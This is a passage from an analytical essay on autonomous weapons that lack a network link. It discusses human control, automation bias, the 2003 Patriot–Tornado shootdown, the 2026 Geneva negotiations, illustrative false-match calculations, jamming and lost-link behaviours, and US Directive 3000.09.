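None of these limits controls the weapon's surroundings. Civilians, for example, can still walk into an area to which the weapon is confined. The crew therefore need some knowledge of who is likely to be there, and they must rely more on forecasts the longer the weapon operates.

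### Three attacks without a link

In the first of three imaginary cases, a frigate launches a munition against a hostile warship's air-defence radar. The munition may search a few square kilometres of open sea for ten minutes, responds only to that type of radar, and carries one warhead. Reconnaissance has just found no other ship nearby. This attack is not under meaningful human control if, as the original premise holds, a person must be able to intervene until impact. It clearly is on Wood's account, and arguably also under the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini make for tightly confined weapons. The attack could still go wrong, for example if the warship surrendered in the seventh minute, because the munition could not detect the surrender. But a torpedo already in the water has the same defect, and it is difficult to see why the munition should count as uncontrolled if the torpedo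 does not.

The second weapon watches a rural road for three days and may attack up to six armoured vehicles. Again nobody can intervene, so the original premise gives the same answer as before, but Wood's account gives two. His remarks about firing into the air imply that the crew control the weapon, however badly they use it. His requirement that users reasonably foresee the outcomes suggests they do not, because nobody can know on Monday who will be driving there on Wednesday. The second answer is more useful because it shows what the crew could change. They could replace the three-day patrol with eighteen four-hour patrols and look at fresh reconnaissance before each launch. They would still have no link to the weapon in flight, but each attack would rest on a judgement made at most a few hours earlier.

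In the third case, a small drone searches one street of a town for ten minutes and attacks the first person it sees carrying a rifle. The limits on area, time and number are as strict as those at sea, but the target type is a problem. A person with a rifle may be a soldier, a police officer or a shopkeeper guarding a shop, and a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. The crew has no setting that reliably separates these people, and a short flight does not help when the judgement was already doubtful at launch. The missing link therefore matters a great deal here. Wood takes his detailed examples from vehicles, and his argument gives little support for using a drone like this one. Some critics, including Amoroso and Tamburrini, also object that a machine should not decide whether a person lives, however accurate it is.

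### Supervisors with a working link

If the drone over the town had a link, a person could watch the video and call off the attack. Whether that would amount to meaningful control depends on what the person can see and how long they have to decide. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on. That person takes part in every shot but has no meaningful control over the weapon.

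Real supervisors know more than that, but they tend to trust machines too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a set of gauges in a simulated flight task. Some of the students had a computer aid that alerted them to problems. The aid was very reliable, but when it failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without it, even though both groups could see the same gauges. The students were not soldiers and nobody's life depended on them, so the percentages don't carry over to a weapons crew, but the experiment does show that people can monitor less well when they have a reliable machine to help them.

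Time pressure makes matters worse. Early in the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing everyone on board. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and according to the British inquiry the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Over-trust in the system was one cause, and another was probably that the Tornado's identification signal was not working. Still, the Patriot crew were at their consoles and could have held fire. Horowitz and Scharre cite the shootdowns as a real example of the "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and it is unclear who is responsible.

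Some defensive weapons leave even less time. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the operator of the Phalanx gun, which protects US warships, exercises judgement by switching on the automatic mode. The operator can also switch it off, but may be unable to assess individual shots before the gun fires them.

Wood concludes from problems of this kind that software which recommends targets to people can undermine control more than an autonomous weapon does. The recommendation influences everything the person thinks afterwards, and someone who trusts the software more than themselves will defer to it. Wood calls such systems "will-offloading". The crew of an unnetworked weapon, by contrast, know that they cannot intervene after launch and must think the attack through beforehand.

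A crew without a link must think carefully before launch, but it may not do so. It can copy last week's settings as thoughtlessly as a supervisor can press a button, and recommendation software may have produced the target list it loads. Wood compares a careful launch with careless supervision. If both crews take equal care, the one with a link has an advantage because it can act on what it learns after launch. Training and a better display can improve supervision over a link, but they can't give a crew without one a way to use late information.

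### "Judgment", "control" and "care"

US policy has never required such a link. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for the update, says it deliberately omits the words "human in the loop". He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile used in an area without communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target with image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch. He thinks these two human decisions supply the necessary judgement, as they do for today's radar-guided missiles.

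Horowitz is more cautious about other weapons. An autonomous tank would face so many different situations that it would probably need a narrower mission and substantial human oversight. When he wrote in May 2025, the 2023 version was still in force, though he noted that the Trump administration could revise or replace it.

According to the same article, Washington has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because US officials think it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have, let alone unguided ones. This objection is fair to raise against ICRAC's version but weaker against Article 36's, which requires adequate information, a deliberate act and accountability. Article 36 also never insisted on the word "meaningful". In 2014 it listed "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as alternatives, and "judgement" or "involvement" as alternatives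 to "control".

Negotiators have found the noun "control" harder to replace. A commander can finish exercising judgement before launch, whereas "control" suggests continuing influence over the weapon afterwards. The Geneva drafts used both words, in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suspects that "meaningful human control" had become too political for some states, and regards the new phrase as derived from it. The qualifier "context-appropriate" lets a government argue that a link is essential over a town and unnecessary at sea. That flexibility is sensible up to a point, but it also lets governments agree on the phrase while disagreeing about how it applies in any actual case.

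In January 2026, before the year's first formal session, the Chair consulted delegations and observers on the draft. A few participants wanted the phrase strengthened to make clear that people must always retain judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In March, the United States instead proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which would have removed the word "control". A commander can act in good faith and still misunderstand a weapon. "Care" requires more than good faith, but it is still a standard for the person's conduct and doesn't specify what the person must be able to do to the weapon. Varella reports that many delegations rejected the proposal as too weak to protect civilians. Some states had objected that "human control" does not appear in existing IHL. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards meet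 the challenges of this century, rather than whether the words are already in the law.

By the final session, the provision was in paragraph 36 of the draft report. The ICRC (2026) valued its four subparagraphs as practical guidance on how people should exercise judgement and control, and Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the paragraph among the key elements to keep. On 3 September, the Chair told delegations that he had adjusted the language on the human role as a compromise between all sides. He moved four paragraphs from the open debate to an informal meeting that evening because many delegations regarded them as a package, according to the United Nations transcript.

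The adopted text kept the word "control" and, according to Human Rights Watch's summary, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. This does not settle when a person has to exercise them. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and judgement do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye also understood paragraph 36(d) to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand.

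This is close to Wood's position, in diplomatic language. It binds nobody else, but no delegation contradicted it before the Chair suspended the meeting. A state that wants to field unnetworked weapons can therefore accept the elements and argue that its limits on target, area and time are the control the elements call for. The strength of that argument depends on whether the crew can foresee what the weapon will do within those limits, but delegations cut the predictability requirement, along with other passages, in the last week.

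## Predictability and how a missing link affects it

Cutting the network link removes some uncertainty about the weapon itself, but it also stops the crew from learning what has changed around the weapon. People who disagree about whether an unnetworked weapon is predictable often mean different things by "predictable".

### Predictable machines and predictable effects

Predictability is how well the people responsible for a weapon can foresee what it will do and what effects it will have in the circumstances of use. The weapon itself is predictable if they know how it will respond to whatever its sensors pick up, for instance that it will attack a tank and ignore a bus. Its effects are predictable only if they also know what the sensors will pick up and who will be nearby.

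Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs as designed. Explainability is how well people can find out why a weapon did what it did. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) links explanation to prediction, saying that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. Suppose software has learned to recognise tanks partly by the churned mud around them. It will do well in trials on muddy ground, and its users will expect it to do as well elsewhere. Only someone who knows why it succeeded can foresee that it may miss a tank on a motorway and attack a tractor in a wet field.

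A weapon can be very reliable and still have effects that nobody can foresee. For example, a mine that explodes whenever something heavier than eight tonnes drives over it might work 999 times in 1,000 and have a fuse that an engineer could explain on one page. But if tanks and grain lorries use the same road, the soldiers who laid the mine can't say which it will destroy. Knowing the traffic would help them predict this, but improving the fuse would not. Conversely, if one in ten of a batch of old shells fails to explode, the shells are unreliable, but gunners who know the failure rate can plan around it.

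The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says a weapon's performance depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensor detects the right information, whether the software and fuse work, and whether the strike is accurate. The imaginary mine fails only on the target profile, because many civilian objects also weigh more than eight tonnes.

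IHL prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and, separately, indiscriminate attacks with otherwise lawful weapons. In the ICRC's view, a weapon falls under the first prohibition if its design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, and using it would amount to "blind firing". Users who understand a weapon can still launch an indiscriminate attack with it. The ICRC gives the example of activating a system against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The missing link matters mainly for this second prohibition, because the lawfulness of such an attack depends on what users can know about a particular place and time.

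### What a crew can foresee better without a link

Cutting the network link arguably makes a weapon more predictable. Nobody can update its software in flight and no other machine can send it data, so engineers can test beforehand the exact software that will fly.

Fixed software makes a machine easier to predict, but it doesn't require cutting the link. Engineers can freeze the software of a linked weapon, and they could build an unlinked one that keeps learning in flight. The ICRC is particularly worried about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after an attack has begun. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS calls for states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Cutting the link does guarantee that nobody outside will change the software during the flight,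 by mistake or on purpose.

Without a network link, a weapon's software cannot be updated remotely during a flight, but it can still change between flights. If the crew receive a new version, trials of the old one are no longer enough to predict how the weapon will behave. The Geneva text therefore included a legal review of later modifications. Pakistan considered this review more important for autonomous weapons than for any earlier weapon, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026.

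Frozen software may still behave differently from one occasion to the next if it is non-deterministic, meaning that it can give different outputs for the same input. In an advocacy paper of June 2026, the ICRC (2026) warns that AI, particularly non-deterministic AI, "exponentially increases unpredictability". "Exponentially" is best read as emphasis, but a munition with such software would be hard to predict with or without a radio.

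The claim about other machines is stronger. Complex swarms can show emergent behaviour, which arises from exchanges between their members, so an engineer may not find it by studying one member alone. The ICRC argues that people can predict such a system only in terms of probabilities, and doubts that a commander could anticipate its effects well enough to limit them as the law requires. A lone munition that receives no data avoids this problem, but it can still interact physically with other weapons. If two unnetworked munitions attack the same convoy, smoke and burning fuel from the first strike may change what the second one's sensor detects.

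The claim that a weapon without a link is easier to test is probably the strongest. To test a linked weapon properly, engineers have to vary the link delay, the video quality, the moment the signal drops and the operator's behaviour. Without a link, they have fewer combinations to try. The remaining difficulty is that they do not control conditions outside the test range.

### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

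The ICRC points out that users need to know whether a sensor performs differently by day and night or in bad weather, just as users of laser-guided bombs must know that smoke can interfere with the laser. Image recognition is harder to judge because engineers can't list in advance everything that might confuse it.

Civilian research shows how much accuracy can drop outside the original test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new set of test photographs for a standard recognition task, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new set, though the models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. A trial may therefore help in choosing between two target-recognition programs but give a poor estimate of how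 often the chosen one will be wrong.

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Claudio Michaelis and colleagues applied 15 kinds of disturbance, including fog, snow and motion blur, to everyday photographs and street scenes at five levels of severity. The performance of standard detection models fell to between 30 and 60 per cent of their performance on clean images. Adding images with altered textures to the training set reduced the loss considerably.

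These models are years old and had no military task, so their error rates can't be used to estimate that of a munition in 2026. But the results do show why an error rate measured on a test range may not hold on a battlefield. The second result also suggests that training for bad conditions as well would help, provided that developers have anticipated those conditions.

Delegations in Geneva disagreed about how closely tests should resemble war. The Chair said on 2 September that the drafters had limited the wording to simulations so that no battleground would become a testing ground. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the simulations to be "realistic", according to the United Nations transcript. The United Kingdom asked for simulations only "when necessary", since other methods might show how a weapon performs. That may be true of a simple fuse, but it is less persuasive for image recognition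 over inhabited land, where a weapon will encounter scenes that no live trial has reproduced.

A crew with a link could see that the software was performing poorly in fog and recall the weapon. Without a link, the crew would have to rely on the forecast and decline to launch if it predicted weather outside the tested range.

### What a crew cannot learn after launch

According to the ICRC, users of an autonomous weapon have to allow for "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" between activation and strike. How much may change depends heavily on the target. A type of enemy submarine keeps its sonar signature and military character for the whole mission, and a merchant ship is unlikely to match it, so the users' information is still good after several hours. If the targets are utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, that information may be out of date in twenty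 minutes, because fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape.

Even a weapon that never misidentified anything could harm bystanders. Like the Harpy, it might correctly match a hostile radar without detecting that forty people had begun to queue for bread beside it. Even with a link, an operator might not see them, since the weapon's camera may have a narrow view. But a patrol or another drone might, and only a link would allow that information to be used. Of the arguments against cutting the link, this is the hardest to answer with better software.

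The past record of autonomous weapons offers limited reassurance about those without a network link. According to the ICRC, almost all those in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time, many are fixed in place, and armed forces use most of them where civilians are absent or excluded. Mines are the major exception, and the ICRC calls their humanitarian consequences unacceptable. A good record for a ship's gun is therefore weak evidence of how an unnetworked munition would perform when searching a rural district for trucks.

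### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Missing information contributed to the loss of the RAF Tornado on 22 March 2003, even though the US Patriot crew were at their controls. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British Board of Inquiry's findings. The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun descending towards an air base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation (anti-radar) missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

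Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile. The criteria in its computer were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them all. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. On this account, the computer worked as programmed and an engineer could have explained the result afterwards, but the people responsible had not foreseen that a friendly aircraft returning home could fit the profile.

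The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had its own voice and data links, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Board thought this picture would probably have helped them and made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even though it was sending no identification signal. It listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that a machine was choosing the targets.

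The poor connection may also have made it harder for the battery to obtain the Mode 1 identification codes. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 query, but the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply. If the power had failed completely, the aircraft presumably would not have answered a Mode 1 query either, so the lack of codes may have mattered less than the lack of a wider air picture.

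Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, stressed that no single cause was to blame. The Board also criticised the rules of engagement, the planning of aircraft routes and the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. Observing the aircraft for longer could therefore have supplied the missing information without a link. Designers of unnetworked weapons can similarly require a match to persist for some time before the weapon attacks, although a fast target may not leave enough time.

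### False matches among 100 vehicles

The more false matches the operator notices, the more a link helps against them. Suppose an area holds 100 civilian vehicles and a munition's software has a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a target. The expected number of false matches is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent.

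With a link, an operator could be required to approve each match. If the operator catches 80 per cent of the errors, the expected number that get through falls to 0.1, and the chance of at least one falls to about 10 per cent. An operator who is tired, rushed or too trusting may catch only 20 per cent. The expected number is then 0.4 and the chance of at least one is about 33 per cent, little better than with no link.

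The next table varies the radius and duration of the search. It assumes that the vehicles are evenly spread, so that doubling the radius quadruples their number, and that the software classifies each vehicle once. In the longer search, 25 new civilian vehicles enter the area every hour.

| Search | Civilian vehicles | Expected false matches, no link | Chance of at least one, no link | Expected, operator catches 80% | Expected, operator catches 20% |
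|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the radius | 25 | 0.125 | 12% | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Original search | 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Original area, four hours longer | 200 | 1.0 | 63% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Double the radius | 400 | 2.0 | 87% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

A munition with no link that searches half the radius avoids errors almost as well as one that searches the full area with a good operator, and much better than one with a poor operator. If an operator would catch 80 per cent of the software's errors, a crew without a link can generally match that by exposing the software to a fifth as many civilian vehicles. But the smaller search also makes the munition less likely to find a real target.

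All these rates are invented. The calculation also counts only false matches, so it omits part of what an operator can do. For example, an operator might call off an attack on a real tank because a school bus had stopped beside it, even though the software had identified the tank correctly. A munition with a single warhead can turn at most one false match into a strike, so for such a weapon the chance of at least one false match matters more than the expected number.

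### Twenty munitions with the same software

The assumption that errors are independent is much less realistic when an army launches many copies of the same weapon. Munitions with identical software tend to make the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions, whereas the mistakes of different gunners vary at least to some extent.

Suppose that twenty of the munitions each search a separate area containing 100 civilian vehicles. At a false-match rate of 0.5 per cent per vehicle, they make ten false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the total will be between four and sixteen on most days. An officer could at least plan on that basis, or decide that that number of errors was unacceptable.

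Suppose instead that the software makes no mistakes in clear weather but misreads 5 per cent of civilian vehicles in fog, and that one day in ten is foggy. The average error rate is still 0.5 per cent. There are no false matches on clear days, but on a foggy day the expected total is 100, and each munition has a 99 per cent chance of making at least one. If the engineers held their trials on ten randomly chosen days, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none of those days was foggy, in which case the engineers would report no errors.

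With a link, a crew who saw the first munition dive at a milk lorry could call off the other nineteen if they recognised the mistake in time. Without one, they could hold back only the munitions still on the launcher. It would therefore make sense to launch unnetworked munitions in small batches and check the results before sending more, even though this gives up some of the surprise and force of a mass attack. A link doesn't remove a flaw that all the munitions share, and an operator looking at the same foggy picture may make the same mistake.

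### The rule on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit

The December 2025 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. A crew must be able both to foresee a weapon's effects and to keep them within legal bounds. If they know that a munition will probably hit a passing lorry but cannot prevent it, they have anticipated the effect without limiting it.

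The rule concerns effects, so it can permit a munition at sea and prohibit the same munition over a town. It does not mention a link, but a crew without one must set every limit before launch. A crew with a link can also count on stopping some strikes later, to the extent that the link and the operator are dependable.

The rule also sets no numerical threshold. Under the ICRC's reading of existing law, the original search in the example would almost certainly be unlawful, because the crew could reasonably expect a civilian vehicle to trigger the weapon when the chance of that was 39 per cent. The smaller search, with a 12 per cent chance, is harder to classify. A lawyer would want to know what alternatives the crew had and how good their evidence for the error rate was.

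The United States told the Group on 2 September 2026 that the paragraph, by then number 32, was unclear and duplicated paragraph 35. It said it could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting but would not support a new prohibition on what existing ones already covered. The ICRC had argued in its August paper that paragraph 32 and the requirements on the machine itself together put into practice the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

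The American objection has some basis in the wording of the customary rule. As the ICRC itself states it, the rule prohibits weapons whose effects their users cannot limit as the law requires, but it doesn't separately require users to anticipate those effects. However, IHL already requires some anticipation under the proportionality rule, because attackers must weigh the civilian harm they expect, and they can't do that if they have no idea what the weapon will hit.

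The rule probably survived in the report that the Group adopted on 4 September, with "must" in place of the December draft's "It is prohibited". A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye listed the rule (paragraph 32) among the provisions that used "must", according to the United Nations transcript.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

Delegations removed a provision that dealt more directly with the machine. The December 2025 draft said that states should ensure, through testing and training, that people understood the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. It did not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable". The July 2026 draft added these four terms in paragraph 39(c), and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed them as "reinstated".

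In August the Chair proposed removing the word "adequate" from the provision as ambiguous and extending predictability from the weapon's operation to its effects. The second change made the requirement far more demanding. A manufacturer can do a lot to make software respond consistently, but it can't predict who will be on a road three months after the sale.

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four terms on 2 September: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It argued that people can judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful only if the system is predictable enough for them to anticipate its behaviour. The system must also be reliable, because their judgement is useful only if it consistently behaves as they anticipated. After an attack, Pakistan argued, individual accountability and effective investigation are impossible unless designers have built in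 traceability and explainability.

Russia had said earlier that morning that it did not understand what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them in practice. It offered to help define them but would not agree merely to mention them. Russia had an interest in a weaker text, but its complaint had some basis. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, an article introducing Holland Michel's study, had already noted that it was unclear how to measure and enforce appropriate thresholds for predictability and understandability.

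The United Kingdom was concerned that delegates might take "traceable" to mean that a strike can be traced back to an accountable commander. Engineers generally use the word for the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. The United Kingdom suggested referring only to explainability, which it regarded as closely related.

The word "adequately" attracted more support. Australia and Singapore wanted either it or "sufficiently" back in the text, and Britain also proposed "sufficiently". No weapon is perfectly predictable, so without such a qualifier the requirement is either impossible to meet or too vague to apply. A qualifier also lets the standard vary with the setting. For example, a false-match rate of 0.5 per cent may be adequate over an empty sea but is plainly inadequate over a busy road. But the state using the weapon decides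 what is adequate, at least until someone investigates.

In the revised draft he presented on 3 September, the Chair kept the disputed provision because many delegations attached great importance to it, and added an explanation of what the terms required. He also softened a neighbouring requirement. According to the United Nations transcript, he asked states to ensure that a system *can be understood*, because it is difficult to ensure that people do understand it. An army could therefore meet the requirement by providing a good manual, even if its crews had not read it.

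The adopted text dropped the four terms but, according to the Chair, still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. If Pakistan's reasoning is right, this requirement implies part of what delegations deleted, because a crew who don't know how a machine will respond to a lorry can't anticipate its effects on a road with lorries. A state could still dispute how much testing this requires, and its critics no longer have an agreed term in the elements for what is missing.

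Traceability and explainability are harder to recover in this way, because they mostly concern what happens after the strike. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* points out that civilian rules on automated data processing already require explanations as part of the response to people the processing has harmed. The campaign group wants a similar legal requirement for weapons, which would rule out some kinds of system and help investigators judge how others were used.

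Without a network link, it is harder to investigate why a weapon struck a particular target. A linked drone can transmit its camera footage, and how closely the object matched the target profile, until the last second. An unnetworked munition usually destroys that record when it explodes, unless it carries a recorder that survives the impact. Its owners can still keep the software version, the target profile and the test results. Investigators could use these to establish how the software would respond to a given image, but they might never learn which image it processed before the strike.

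## Jamming and what a weapon does when its link fails

A crew that launches a linked weapon expects to keep contact with it but may lose the link halfway to the target. From then on, the weapon follows instructions that somebody loaded before take-off, perhaps months earlier and for a different battlefield.

### How jamming breaks a link

A receiver can pick out a radio signal only if the signal is strong enough compared with the surrounding noise. A jammer transmits enough noise on the same frequencies that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. The jammer does not need to damage the weapon or decode anything the pilot sends.

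The effect of jamming depends heavily on distance, because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, the ratio of noise to command strength at the drone is (*p*/*j*)², where *p* is the drone's distance from the pilot and *j* its distance from the jammer. Suppose the jammer stands beside a target 11 km from the pilot. The commands are 100 times as strong as the noise when the drone has flown 1 km, but only a hundredth as strong when it has 1 km to go. The link may therefore hold for most of the flight and fail on the final approach.

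Commands and video travel in opposite directions, so one can fail without the other. A jammer near the target can drown out the commands sent to the drone, so the pilot still sees the video but cannot steer or abort. A jammer near the pilot can block the video while the commands still get through. When the link fails, the drone's software may be unable to distinguish jamming from a hill that blocks the signal.

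Satellite navigation is easier to jam because the satellites are about 20,000 km away. A jammer at 10 km is 2,000 times closer, so each watt it transmits arrives 4 million times as strong. Even if the satellite's antenna concentrates its power to the equivalent of 500 watts, the signal from a one-watt jammer arrives about 8,000 times as strong. Receivers can find a satellite signal well below the noise because they know its pattern, but strong enough jamming will hide it. An enemy may send false navigation signals instead of noise.

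A weapon that needs neither commands nor satellites keeps working through jamming, though not always accurately. Small errors in its accelerometers push it further off course over time. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts it off by ½ × 0.01 × *t*² metres after *t* seconds, which is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. A camera that matches the ground to a stored map can correct the drift, but not over open sea and perhaps not over fresh snow.

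### Five lost-link behaviours

Designers have to decide how long the signal must be missing before the link counts as lost, and what the weapon does then. With a limit of two seconds, flying behind a barn may trigger that response, while with a limit of two minutes a drone may fly several kilometres before it responds.

| Behaviour | Who made the last decision about a target? | What can go wrong? |
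|---|---|---|
| Return | Nobody needs to, because the attack ends | If the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, the drone may miss its base. It carries a live warhead towards its own side and may lead the enemy to the crew |
| Wait for the link | The pilot decides if the link comes back | The battery may run out, or the enemy may shoot the drone down, and the warhead falls on whatever is below |
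| Self-destruct | Nobody needs to, because the attack ends | A short dropout destroys a working weapon, and the explosion can injure people nearby |
| Continue to a chosen target | The pilot, before the link failed | Nobody can call off the strike if a bus pulls up. The software may lose the target and follow something next to it |
| Search for a new target | The software, within an area and category that people set | The software may mistake a tractor for a tank, or find a real tank beside a queue of civilians, and nobody sees either |

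If a weapon returns, waits or self-destructs when it loses its link, the enemy can save a tank by switching on a jammer, so armed forces want weapons that continue the attack. But continuing to a truck that a pilot has already chosen is very different from searching for one that nobody has seen.

Designers can also combine these behaviours, as in a fictional scenario that Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the US Army Cyber Institute describes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Jamming isolates a group of reconnaissance drones from their operators. The drones then fly in turn to areas chosen before launch, and their software looks for objects on a list of important enemy systems. When a drone finds one, it works out the object's position and flies back towards the place where it lost its link. Once it is in contact again, it transmits the coordinates, so a person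 can still decide whether to attack the object with artillery or another weapon.

A drone that lost its link 8 km back and flies at 80 km an hour needs six minutes to return to that point, and a truck moving at 40 km an hour covers 4 km in that time. The scheme therefore suits targets that stay put. Corbett also notes that the techniques it needs exist separately, but that no military drone combined them when he wrote.

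### How jamming can remove the supervisor

An enemy can change how a weapon works by jamming its link. Suppose an enemy officer hears the drone described earlier, whose software searches for armoured vehicles after a minute without a link, and switches on a jammer to protect a column of tanks. The officer wants to stop the attack, but after a minute the software takes over from the pilot and begins to look for any vehicle that fits its profile. The officer has determined when and where the attack goes unsupervised, which could be over an empty field or a village, but has not chosen the target.

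The crew's own side may cause the same change by accident if its jammers interfere with the drone. In either case, the people who accepted the fallback remain responsible for it, because they knew that links fail and chose what the drone would do when that happened.

They also need to judge the weapon by how it will usually operate. In the earlier invented example, a munition searching among 100 civilian vehicles had a 39 per cent chance of at least one false match without a link, and about 10 per cent if an operator caught four errors in five. If jamming cuts the link on 70 per cent of flights, the overall chance is about 0.7 × 39 + 0.3 × 10, or 30 per cent. A legal review that assumed a working link would understate this risk by a factor of three.

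UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) is a tool for examining changes of this kind. It sets out missions in fictional wars and lets users vary the conditions while the main facts stay the same. The variables include communications degradation, civilian presence and the reliability of intelligence, and each has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain variant. According to UNODA, UNIDIR ran four workshops with these scenarios for delegates during the final week of the Geneva talks.

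The same method applies to the fallback drone, which is not one of UNIDIR's scenarios. In the favourable variant, the link holds and the pilot picks each target. In the adverse variant, the link fails before the drone reaches the road, so software selects every target. In the uncertain variant, the link drops and returns every half-minute. The fallback never starts, because no outage lasts a full minute, but the pilot sees the road only intermittently. The pilot may order an attack based on a picture that is 30 seconds old, and an order to abort may not arrive. This variant is the easiest to overlook because the pilot is formally in control throughout.

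Persi Paoli and colleagues give no legal answers, but they suggest that planners can also start from what the law requires and work back to the technical features a weapon needs, such as a human override or a more resilient link. This drone, for example, might be set to search if it loses its link over an empty stretch of sea, but to return if that happens over a road that civilians use.

### The US rule on lost communications

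The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons carried by unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that nobody had previously selected. It could still continue to a target that had already been chosen.

That sentence is no longer in force. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) cancelled the 2012 version and omits that sentence. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official article by Garamone, nevertheless said at the time that the core of the policy "remains unchanged".

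Both things can be true because the old sentence was part of a list of weapons that could go through the ordinary approval process. A drone that searched for new targets after losing its link did not qualify, so it needed approval from senior officials, but the directive did not ban it. The 2023 version uses a different test with nearly the same effect. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A search that starts when the link fails is such a mode, so the drone's developers need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, even if they expect pilots to fly it by hand almost all the time.

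The word "intended" makes the 2023 version weaker. The 2012 rule required engineers to prevent a lost link from leading to a new target, whatever the cause. Under the new wording, a drone whose tracking software jumps from the chosen truck to another after losing contact has no *intended* autonomous mode, so its makers could avoid senior review. They would still have to test it, because the directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

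Another provision of the 2023 directive comes close to a lost-link rule. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. If the link is down, it cannot get that input, so it must break off. But the provision allows the attack to proceed if the commander intended the search to continue after the link failed.

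The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones.

The 2023 directive may be replaced. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That put the deadline in early September. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. If a revision changes the current definitions or exemptions, a search after link loss may no longer trigger senior review.

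### Evidence from Ukraine

No war has tested radio links as heavily as the one in Ukraine. Its most common strike weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using live video from its camera. Russia built about two million FPV drones in 2025 and Ukraine closer to three million, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group.

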